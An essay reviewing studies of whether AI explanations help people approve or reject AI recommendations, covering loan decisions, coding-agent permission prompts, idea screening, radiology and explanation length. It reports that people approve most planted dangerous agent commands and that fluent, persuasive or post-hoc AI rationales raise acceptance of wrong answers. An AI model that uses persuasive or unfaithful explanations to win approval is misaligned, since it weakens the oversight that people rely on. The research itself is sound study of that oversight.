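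People also liked being given reasons in an experiment with robots. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed 149 participants (96 students on an AI course and 53 lay people) videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. All three took the same steps, but one gave reasons for each step, one only described it ("I will move right"), and one displayed unlabelled numbers from its decision procedure. Participants ranked the robots on confidence, intelligence, understandability, friendliness and how willing they were to give the robot a second chance.

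Overall, the robot that gave reasons had 5.5 times greater odds of a higher rank than the one that described its actions. The preference was much clearer among the students. Lay people showed a significant preference only on friendliness.

These rankings reflect participants' impressions of the robots. Participants could only watch, and because the robots behaved identically, there were no better or worse actions to distinguish. Ehsan and colleagues also trained a language system to produce plausible rationales, while a separate procedure chose the robots' steps, so the justifications given by the highest-ranked robot had played no part in its decisions.

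A plain description may be more useful to someone deciding whether to approve an action than these rankings suggest. If the system says "I will delete the 2019 orders", the shop owner can check whether that fits her aims. "I am making the page faster for you" is friendlier but gives her less information.

### Reasons that people would rather not see

Experiments usually show people the AI's explanation, but in *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), Chan let them choose whether to see it. The experiment used real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. Chan recruited 2,512 people online to act as loan officers, according to Rand's *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* (2026). They saw pairs of requests from unemployed borrowers. In each pair, the AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%.

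The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores for borrowers, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Participants who earned a larger bonus if the borrower repaid were more likely than others to look at the scores and less likely to look at the explanations. In a condition that drew attention to checking for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants whose pay didn't depend on repayment.

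Laziness can't easily explain that gap, because it almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones, even though the explanations presumably took about as long to read. The original explanations could reveal that the AI penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, and participants who learned this were more likely to override the recommendation that maximised profit. Chan interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance, in which people skip the explanation so they can earn the bonus with a clear conscience.

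Ideal decision-makers can ignore unhelpful information, so extra information never makes their decisions worse, but real people can't always ignore what they have read. The loans also show that approving an action involves more than checking a prediction, because the person making the decision may find it unacceptable even when the risk score is accurate. A study that judged decisions only by whether loans were repaid would record the overrides as mistakes.

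A second experiment, without the conflict over fairness, found a different problem. The AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants stated how much they would pay for an explanation showing whether this was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

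That news makes the explanation more valuable. If the explanation shows that the rating rests on the gap, the participant, knowing the gap is harmless, has good reason to disregard the rating. Without it, the participant can't tell whether the AI counted the gap against the borrower. Even so, the average price people would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the experimenters walked them through the logic, in which case it increased by 23.7%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Users who know something relevant that the AI doesn't may therefore gain most from its reasons without realising that they should ask for them.

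### Do people read permission requests?

Coding agents have made approval routine, sometimes with hundreds of requests in a session. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 it was reporting 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. A better test is to include a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

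By the measure used for answers, these testers accepted 86.4% of wrong proposals. If they accepted harmless requests at the same 97% rate as ordinary users, their discernment, the gap between the two rates, was about 11 points. Their attention also seems to decline with repeated prompts, as they caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had less to lose than most users because they were working in an artificial environment, not in their own code. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published the results while making that reviewer the default for many customers, who now see far fewer approval requests. But only a very large correction would make 13.6% reassuring, and the company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes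 to live systems.

People describe their own reviewing more favorably. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. Participants also described reaching a point where they had too many requests to review one by one. Self-reports can't show how many respondents would have caught the planted command, but about half didn't claim to read requests carefully.

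Many users have stopped approving individual actions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the approval prompts switched off. Of the 290 reports about agents and files, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without approval. This resembles another of Yudkowsky's arguments against expecting tools to prevail, that most software runs without consulting anyone because human advice usually isn't worth the trouble of getting. For example, a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval.

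Users who stop approving each action may still supervise the AI system. Experienced users let Claude Code work for longer without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They may be watching for signs of trouble instead of judging every command in advance. That works for a badly written function, which they can revert, but a deletion that takes half a second may finish before they can stop it.

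Developers who use agents also have to review the code the agents write. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied code review and permission prompts separately, so little is known about whether people who read an agent's code closely look equally closely at what it asks to do. The approval figures show that people often fail to examine the action, but none compares requests that state a reason with otherwise identical requests that don't, so it is unclear whether a better explanation would make people look.

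Limited evidence suggests that the content of a request affects whether users approve it. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work, and Anthropic found that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan lets users compare the whole approach with what they wanted while it is still easy to change. But the difference could also arise because plans interrupt users less often, or because rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a small revision.

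## Do explanations lead to better decisions than a bare recommendation?

Researchers have often compared AI predictions with and without explanations. People usually make about as many correct decisions either way. Those who see explanations tend to accept more proposals, both right and wrong. Nobody has yet made this comparison for permission prompts.

### The first comparisons

Some early studies did find that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in all of these studies, the AI alone was more accurate than both the people alone and the best human-AI team. When the AI is that much better, people become more accurate just by accepting more of its proposals, and letting the AI decide alone would be more accurate still.

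Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants, and tested it on three datasets. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a similar result from a simpler design. Participants made binary decisions about real-world data without AI help, with AI predictions alone, or with both predictions and explanations. The predictions tended to improve decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

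Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many separate studies, have similar findings. The first, by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), found that explanations that list features or rules often don't improve decisions more than the prediction alone does, according to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026).

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, and including an explanation made no significant difference. This benchmark is demanding because the combination can count as a loss even when the AI helps the person. If a person alone is right 60% of the time, the AI alone 90% and the two together 85%, the person has improved by 25 points but the combination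 is still 5 points worse than the AI.

The average effect can also be near zero because explanations help in some tasks and do harm in others, so the individual experiments are still worth examining.

### Do more persuasive explanations help?

In most of the older studies, the explanations were charts, highlighted words or lists of features. Language models can now write an argument for almost any prediction, and people seem to like these arguments. Marusich and colleagues describe work by Martens and others in which people found written accounts more convincing than the underlying technical explanations in at least 90% of cases. The accounts also tended to help people understand the model's reasoning, but had no effect on whether people agreed with its decisions.

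Marusich and colleagues tested whether such text improves decisions that have a right answer. They recruited 320 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course, using facts such as study time, absences and past failures. The other half predicted whether an American earned more than about $108,000 a year, using details such as age, job and education.

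OpenAI's GPT-4o made the predictions and was right about two-thirds of the time on the student task and about three-quarters of the time on the income task. In each task, 40 people saw only the prediction, and three other groups of 40 also saw an explanation. The researchers asked GPT-4o for ordinary explanations for one group, explanations in "a persuasive style" for another, and explanations in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" for the third.

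The three explanations of each case supported the same prediction and were similar in length. The ordinary explanation for a student with two absences and no failed classes included the point that regular attendance helps students keep up. The propaganda version ended with the claim that any other view was "a baseless attack on this student's evident potential and determination".

The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, and people could answer only once it had finished. Each person made 20 decisions. After each one, they rated their confidence and learned whether they had been right.

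Marusich and colleagues predicted that stronger persuasion would raise reliance, lower accuracy and worsen calibration. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions (p = .44), and they found no substantial effect on calibration. Reliance differed, but the ordinary explanations raised it most.

| Shown with the prediction | Reliance compared with the prediction alone | People who were more accurate than the AI |
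|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 24 of 80 |
| Ordinary explanation | Higher (p = .03) | 25 of 80 |
| Persuasive explanation | Possibly higher (p < .09) | 18 of 80 |
| Propaganda | No clear increase | 19 of 80 |

The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. Some participants may have found the propaganda unconvincing, which would explain why reliance gradually declined. They also took much longer to answer after reading it, although timing started only when the text was complete.

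In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed right ones noticeably more often than wrong ones. With explanations, people followed wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large as for right ones.

That could explain why accuracy stayed flat. If the AI is right 70% of the time, a 5-point rise in reliance adds 2 points in the accuracy formula, and a 5-point fall in discernment subtracts 2.1. Explanations could therefore change people's behaviour quite a lot while barely changing accuracy.

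The experiment could also have missed a small real effect. With 80 people per condition making 20 decisions each, the difference between two conditions is uncertain by at least three points either way due to chance alone. A two-point gain would be hard to detect, though it could still matter to a school that makes thousands of these predictions.

A bigger limitation is that the participants knew nothing about the students beyond what was on the screen. A teacher might know that a student has just changed schools, and an explanation could show her that the AI's recommendation didn't account for this. Specialists may also be better at spotting bad advice. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes research on skin diagnosis in which clinicians were more likely than non-experts to catch the AI's errors.

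GPT-4o was also an old model by the time the study came out. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found broadly similar patterns in the text, so they don't expect newer models to change the results much. However, they haven't shown the newer explanations to people.

### Screening ideas for MIT Solve

A field experiment at MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures, studied a decision more like one someone might make at work. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues asked 228 people to screen 48 submissions to the platform's 2024 health equity challenge, deciding whether each should go forward to outside judges.

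To pass, a submission must be complete and intelligible, have at least a prototype, address the challenge, use technology, and be good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. MIT Solve's staff consider the first and last criteria subjective and the other three objective.

GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the 48 submissions and failing the other 28. Each screener worked in two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendations alone, and recommendations with a written rationale for each criterion. A timer counted down two and a half minutes per submission. The screeners made 3,002 decisions in total.

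The table shows the share of decisions that matched GPT-4's recommendation. People without AI never saw the recommendation, so their figure is how often they happened to agree with it. The last two rows are derived from the effects Lane and colleagues report.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation alone | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
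| Fail | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Most of the effect came from the recommendation. The rationale added only two points overall, but it made a large difference when GPT-4 rejected a submission on subjective grounds. This fits the idea that explanations are most persuasive when people can't easily check them. A screener can tell from the application whether there is a prototype, but not whether the idea deserves a reviewer's time.

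Screeners who clicked around more were also more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it gave an objective reason for failure and included a rationale. Looking more closely may have helped them find grounds to disagree, or they may have already disagreed and looked for support. Lane and colleagues didn't control how much people clicked, so we can't tell which from their data.

Agreement with GPT-4 doesn't measure how good the decisions were. The researchers' conclusions about decision quality have changed considerably since the 2024 version of the paper.

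That version mostly measured agreement. It suggested that conflicting rationales could prompt people to think harder, but warned that people sometimes accepted them uncritically. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary for executives, described the rationales more favorably, as particularly effective, partly because screeners followed them more often. But a supplementary analysis already in the paper found that people who saw only the recommendations picked better submissions, as rated by external judges, than people with rationales or people without AI.

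In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), both groups with AI outperformed the group without it. The group that saw rationales followed the AI's recommendations more often than the group that saw only the recommendations, but did not perform better.

The 2026 version, which compares decisions with those of an expert panel, is more negative. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that bare recommendations improved people's decisions, but recommendations with rationales didn't. People who saw rationales rejected substantially more submissions that the panel thought should advance. Lane and colleagues argue that people read the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves, and so missed chances to correct GPT-4.

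Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that the rationales also reduced the opposite error, advancing a submission that the panel would reject. The rationales seem to have made people stricter, which could be an improvement in some settings, such as a bank looking for fraud. At MIT Solve, though, outside judges still review a weak submission that passes screening, while a strong one that fails is eliminated.

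MIT Solve normally has two people screen each submission separately and discuss any disagreement. This process would catch many mistakes made by only one screener, but probably not a mistake that both made because they read the same rationale.

I would give the comparison with experts more weight than the agreement rates, with some reservations. Only four experts provided the benchmark, according to Okoone, and their verdicts are opinions about young ventures rather than evidence of which ones succeeded. GPT-4's strictness was also partly the researchers' choice, because they required a score of at least 75% on every criterion, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. With a lower threshold, GPT-4 would have recommended fewer rejections, leaving fewer cases in which its rationales could persuade people to reject good ideas.

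The three versions also describe the same experiment, so the later ones reinterpret the earlier result rather than replicate it. Wright and Okoone both call the 228 screeners experienced evaluators, but 156 of them were students or recent graduates whom the researchers classed as non-experts.

### Well-rated explanations of energy forecasts

If people can't tell helpful explanations from merely fluent ones, perhaps developers could grade the explanations and filter out the bad ones. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether highly rated explanations help with decisions. They used language models in place of human readers, so the results are at best suggestive about human users.

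In one study, software forecast a French household's weekly electricity use, and two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned the forecast and its SHAP scores into short written explanations. In an earlier study by the same group, explanations from these models averaged 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 in automated quality ratings.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also served as the readers. They made 2,730 judgements across five experiments, in tasks such as estimating the size of a forecast's error or predicting how the forecast would respond to different inputs. The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in any experiment, but the uncertainty was wide enough that a modest benefit remains possible in several of them.

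In one experiment, some readers received the explanation for the week in question, while others received a placebo, an explanation written for a different week.

| Explanation shown | Accuracy | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Correct week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having text to read raises confidence, regardless of its content. Their results give this some support, but the increases are small, and the increase with the wrong week's explanation was not quite statistically significant (p = .051).

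A test with corrupted data gave a much clearer result. The researchers changed the household's past consumption so that winter weeks looked too low and summer weeks too high, which made the forecasts unreliable. Readers flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanations, but only 15% when they saw explanations.

The readers also raised fewer false alarms about normal forecasts (1.7% instead of 5%). They had become more accepting of forecasts in general, much as people do in the human experiments, and their discernment fell from 25 points to about 13.

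The explanations correctly reported which inputs drove each forecast, but they presented implausible consumption figures without comment, which made a bad forecast look reasonable. A warning that the inputs were unusual for the season would have been more useful than an accurate account of how the software had used them.

Lukassen and colleagues think the problem may be worse with people, because fluent text sways them more. That is plausible, but people can also skip the text or remember relevant facts themselves, such as having left the heating on all January. The corrupted-data test would be worth repeating with human readers.

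### How firm is the case against explanations?

These findings don't show that explanations generally make decisions worse, and one research team has already had to retreat from a similar claim. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), Cohen and colleagues first published their experiments under the title "The Persuasion Paradox". People who saw fluent explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's estimate of its own chance of being right.

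In August 2026, the researchers posted a revision with a more neutral title. The percentages hadn't changed, but the differences between the four kinds of support they tested were not statistically significant (p = .055). They now conclude that no single kind works best everywhere. A 21-point gap is still large, and p = .055 doesn't rule out a real difference, so a bigger experiment might well confirm the original claim.

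A more general problem is that these studies use tasks in which people can't easily check the AI's proposals. Nobody can check a student's final result in advance, and a screener has little chance of confirming in two and a half minutes that an idea is unoriginal, so on Fok and Weld's account we should expect explanations to fail here. The results are still useful because organisations use AI for such decisions. But we can learn little from them about how explanations affect a programmer who can run the code or a lawyer who can open the cited judgment.

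Explanations have done better when they were easy to check, as with the highlighted paths in the large mazes. They did worse in a reading task where checking the explanation took as much work as the task itself (Stanford HAI, *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*).

Marusich and colleagues also cite a positive result from a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival as a sign that the effect may depend on the task. Yesil (2026) reports in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* that visual annotations on the scans helped clinicians make better decisions. A mark on a scan shows clinicians where to look, and they have the training to judge what is there.

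However, Yesil also reports that clinicians lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. The annotations may therefore have helped just by making clinicians accept more advice, the same problem Bansal and colleagues found in the early studies.

People can also benefit from information that doesn't let them check the answer. In 2024, Marusich and other colleagues found that people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw the prediction alone. The later experiment on persuasive explanations drew on the same set of students and incomes, so there was probably room to improve people's decisions about these cases, even though several paragraphs of argument from GPT-4o didn't improve them.

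## Is a brief explanation better than a full one?

The three styles of explanation that GPT-4o wrote about students and incomes were similar in length, so comparing them can't show whether a single sentence would have worked better. Researchers who varied the length have mostly found that more text makes people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The best evidence for fuller explanations is that radiologists made more correct diagnoses when the AI explained its reasoning step by step, but the AI's own diagnoses were also more accurate in that format.

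### What the extra text contains

Suppose a car won't start, and an AI system tells the driver that the battery is flat because the headlights are dim. The system could make this explanation fuller in at least four ways:

- More words: dim headlights are a classic sign of a flat battery, and many drivers have this problem in winter.
- More reasoning steps: dim headlights mean low voltage, and the starter motor needs far more current than the headlights, so it can't turn the engine.
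- More alternatives: the cause could also be a loose cable or a worn starter motor.
- More evidence: a voltmeter should show about 12.6 volts across a charged battery, and a reading well below 12 would mean that it is flat.

The driver can test the diagnosis with the voltmeter. The reasoning steps help only if the driver knows enough about cars to notice a mistake in them, and the alternatives matter mostly if the battery turns out to be fine. The remark about winter gives the driver nothing to check, though it may make the diagnosis sound more certain.

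Length and content are hard to separate in an experiment. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) tested whether explanations could steer people towards more sustainable options. Explanations that described a benefit or mentioned what other people choose shifted choices. Those that brought up sustainability without doing either averaged 29 words and had no effect. Word count didn't clearly predict what people chose, but the paper argues against adjusting for it statistically, because describing a benefit makes an explanation longer. Most comparisons of short and long explanations have this problem, so it helps to check what the additional text contained.

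### Leaving things out or simplifying them

A designer can shorten an explanation by leaving parts out or by simplifying the parts that remain. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the two with terms borrowed from formal logic. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system ("the whole truth"). If a bank's software weighs twenty facts about a borrower, an explanation that names only the two that counted most is sound but incomplete. An explanation that describes the software as a simple rule about income is unsound.

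Kulesza and colleagues tested explanations with different combinations of soundness and completeness, using a music recommender and 17 people without a background in computer science. The software chose songs by combining 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as loudness and tempo. The soundest explanations showed four of the real trees. Less sound ones showed a single tree that imitated all 100, or only one test, such as a song's loudness. The most complete explanations also included a diagram of the whole process and showed all 15 listeners with similar tastes whose favourites the software had used.

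The researchers expected moderately sound and complete explanations to strike the best balance, but most people who saw them understood the recommender poorly. Three of the four best scores for understanding came from people who saw the soundest and most complete explanations. People who saw sound but incomplete explanations scored among the worst. Those who saw complete but heavily simplified explanations found them well worth the effort, but this group also gave the three lowest trust ratings. One participant in the group couldn't see why the software "keeps going back to" loudness.

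Readers also couldn't tell simplification from omission. Their ratings of the explanations' accuracy and completeness differed by only 1.5 points on average on a 21-point scale. Someone who reads a short explanation may therefore not know what the writer has cut.

This is only weak evidence for giving people long explanations of individual decisions. Only four or five people read each version, and the researchers measured how well they understood the recommender, not whether they chose better songs. Such understanding matters most to someone who will use a system for months and wants to correct its mistakes. The researchers could also base their explanations on the software's actual rules, whereas a language model's account of its own reasoning can be long and detailed without being sound.

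### More words

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested length more directly. In this study, 179 people each estimated the chance that a language model's answer was right for 40 questions. Some people saw multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and others saw trivia questions. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and some with a short one (24 to 34 words). The rest had only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

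People thought an answer was more likely to be right when it had a short explanation than when it had none, and more likely still when it had a long one. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was scored as the chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. People averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

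The way the researchers produced the explanations helps explain this. They prompted the model to explain its answer only after it had chosen one, so it defended wrong answers as fully as right ones. Most readers also knew too little about the subjects to spot the flaws. When people rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own choice was right 33% of the time, while the answer they rejected was right 39% of the time.

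The scores were probably lower than they would be in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues had the models express high, medium or low certainty regardless of how certain they were, so the wording was often misleading. People who saw the models' default explanations scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78.

In a further analysis, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose stated certainty matched the model's internal probability. People's estimates were then better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with the default explanations. A few accurate words about certainty therefore seem to have helped more than an extra paragraph of argument. People didn't give more correct answers, though, because those who doubted an answer rarely knew a better one.

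### More reasoning steps

Extra text might be more useful if it gives reasoning that readers can follow. Logic problems test this well because a careful reader can check every step without outside knowledge. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Everyone had help from an AI system that was right on five of the ten.

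One group saw only the AI's answers. Another saw each answer with a summary of the reasoning trace, and a third saw the full trace.

| Shown to participants | Correct out of 10 | Own estimate of their score | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Answer and summary | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

Neither kind of trace raised scores, though Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that both would. Both did raise trust. All three groups greatly overestimated how well they had done, and the full-trace group was furthest off. Its members were on average about 81% confident in their answers and got about 55% right.

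The comparison between summaries and bare answers is fairly well controlled, since GPT-5 produced both. The difference of 0.07 questions could easily be due to chance, and the spread of scores implies that any benefit from the summaries was probably smaller than a quarter of a question. The result for trust is a little less certain, because only people who saw reasoning had to rate its usefulness after every problem, and these repeated ratings may have affected how they felt about the AI.

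The poor result for full traces is much harder to interpret. GPT-5's full traces are hidden, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model whose traces are visible. They chose problems on which the two models did equally well, but one model's writing could still be clearer than the other's. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the final answer, while the summary group saw it straight away.

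Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped by giving people a chance to think for themselves before they saw the AI's answer. It may have helped those who used the time to think, but anyone who didn't press it had to work out the AI's answer from the trace, and may have missed right answers that the other groups could read directly. The lower scores could therefore come from the length of the traces, the way they were written or the button. A fair test would compare full traces with summaries of the same traces.

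People's accounts of how they used the AI give some support to the idea that length discouraged checking. In the full-trace group, 21% described comparing the AI's reasoning with their own, and 35% said they mostly took its answers. In the summary group, 29% described comparing and 28% said they mostly took the answers. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and one person asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". These differences are small and self-reported, so they don't establish whether length discouraged checking.

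### Why did step-by-step reasoning help radiologists?

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues) found a clear benefit from longer explanations. In the study, 101 American radiologists were asked to diagnose 20 real patients from a short description and one or two scans, typing in their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

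A control group worked without AI. The other three groups each saw GPT-4's diagnosis in a different format: a short output of about 63 words with little or no explanation, a step-by-step explanation of about 189 words, or a list of about 209 words giving five possible diagnoses with reasons for each.

The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). It was also 7.2 points more accurate than the short-output group, but the confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true benefit could be very small. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

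Their figures on when radiologists followed GPT-4 don't fit that conclusion well. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation contained errors.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short output | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step by step | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| Five diagnoses (first on the list) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the short output. If the steps had helped them catch errors, they should have followed fewer. They followed correct diagnoses more often with the steps, especially when the explanation was faulty (94%, compared with 81% for the short output). This is surprising if the steps helped by letting radiologists check the reasoning, because faulty reasoning should have made them more doubtful.

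The step-by-step prompt also changed GPT-4's answers. One patient had a growth in an eye that had been blind for years, and many more in her liver. GPT-4 correctly identified a melanoma of the eye that had spread in its step-by-step explanation, but left melanoma out of its list of five diagnoses.

Over all 20 cases, GPT-4 was right in 16 with step-by-step explanations and in 15 with the short output. To see how much this could matter, suppose radiologists follow 90% of right diagnoses and 30% of wrong ones in both formats. Let r be the chance that they find the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one. One more right case in 20 then raises their accuracy by:

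5 points × (0.9 − 0.7r)

This is 4.5 points if they never find the right diagnosis themselves and 1 point if they always do. The improvement in GPT-4's answers could therefore account for anywhere from about a seventh to more than half of the 7.2-point benefit.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did best. But when they looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step explanations. Radiologists got 94.0% of these cases right with step-by-step explanations, 89.6% with the short output and 95.8% with the list. This second comparison is easier to trust, but it leaves fewer cases, and the high scores suggest that GPT-4 was right about most of them, so they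 probably can't show much about whether an explanation helps people catch errors.

The radiologists' results don't necessarily conflict with those from the logic problems. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the step-by-step cases, so following it more often usually helped, whereas the AI in the logic experiment was right only half the time. The explanations also differed. GPT-4's text about the eye patient gives the diagnosis first and then the findings that support it, so it is more like one of GPT-5's summaries than a raw reasoning trace, although researchers call both GPT-4's text and raw traces "chain of thought".

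### More alternatives

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses weren't significantly more accurate than those with no AI, and they followed the first one in most of the cases where it was wrong. This is surprising, since doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so radiologists are less likely to think of a sixth. They cite older research which found that people tend to overlook causes missing from a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. But GPT-4's mistakes also differed between formats. Its first listed diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, compared with four for the step-by-step explanations, and the additional mistakes may have been more tempting.

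A shorter list would have contained just as many correct diagnoses. The correct diagnosis came first in 13 of the 20 cases and second in another three. It was never among the last three options, which made up more than half of the list, but the radiologists still had to read the reasons for them.

Splitting advice into parts can cause a similar problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a single piece of AI advice with separate advice from each type of data the system had used. Separate advice made people less likely to override the AI correctly when it was wrong. Written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance.

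These results aren't evidence against listing alternatives in an approval request. The radiologists could have thought of other diagnoses themselves, but the shop owner is unlikely to think of a database index unless someone mentions it.

### Is there a best length?

A medium-length explanation might work best if very short ones leave people with nothing to examine and very long ones tire them out. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a pattern like this in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 of GPT-5's responses to questions from a critical-thinking test. Each response contained an analysis and a yes/no conclusion. In seven, the researchers had made the conclusion wrong but left the analysis unchanged, so a careful reader could catch the error by noticing the mismatch.

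The researchers then sorted the responses into thirds by length. The table converts their estimates into acceptance rates.

| Length of response | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | 71.5% | 75.5% | −4.0 points |
| Middle third | 81.1% | 45.8% | 35.3 points |
| Longest third | 79.5% | 69.3% | 10.2 points |

These differences are large, but they depend on very few responses. The three groups had only seven wrong responses in total, an average of just over two each, so one unusually obvious contradiction in the middle group could have produced much of the effect. The confidence intervals are also wide. People caught an estimated 54% of errors in the middle group (36% to 71%) and 31% in the longest (17% to 49%).

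Friedman and colleagues also didn't write short, medium and long versions of the same response. GPT-5 may have written more about the harder questions, in which case the longer responses also dealt with harder questions. Their statistical model allowed for differences between questions but apparently not between people, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't set a word limit, because a length that is "medium" in one experiment can be short or long in another. Friedman and colleagues' responses ran from 42 to 150 words, with a median of 70. The short output in the radiology experiment averaged 63 words, and some of the long explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested were no longer than this. The pattern may also depend on the errors having been planted only in the conclusions, since a reader then needs enough analysis to see the contradiction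 but not so much that it gets lost. That contradiction is usually missing when a model makes its own mistakes, because the analysis supports the wrong conclusion.

### Reasons on a very small screen

A smartwatch screen has little room for text. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) had 44 people watch short videos filmed from a smartwatch wearer's point of view and imagine being that person. A simulated watch then recommended an action, such as searching for a cooking video, which they could accept or dismiss. Depending on the version, the watch showed no explanation, a few lines of scrollable text, or four icons with brief labels for the wearer's goal, activity, location and the object in use.

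People took about 4.6 seconds longer per decision with the text than with no reason, and about 1.9 seconds longer with the icons. They also found the icons less effort to read than the text. Their acceptance rate for recommendations was about 7 percentage points higher with the icons than with either the text or no reason, but they tended to be less satisfied with the icons as explanations. Many found the symbols or the connections between them hard to follow, and some complained that all four gave the same information.

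The higher acceptance rate doesn't show that people chose better, because Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether the accepted recommendations suited the situation. The AI was unsure about half of the recommendations, and useful reasons should have led people to reject more of those, but the researchers report only a combined acceptance rate. They suspect that the icons left people less time to overthink and made the recommendations seem trustworthy.

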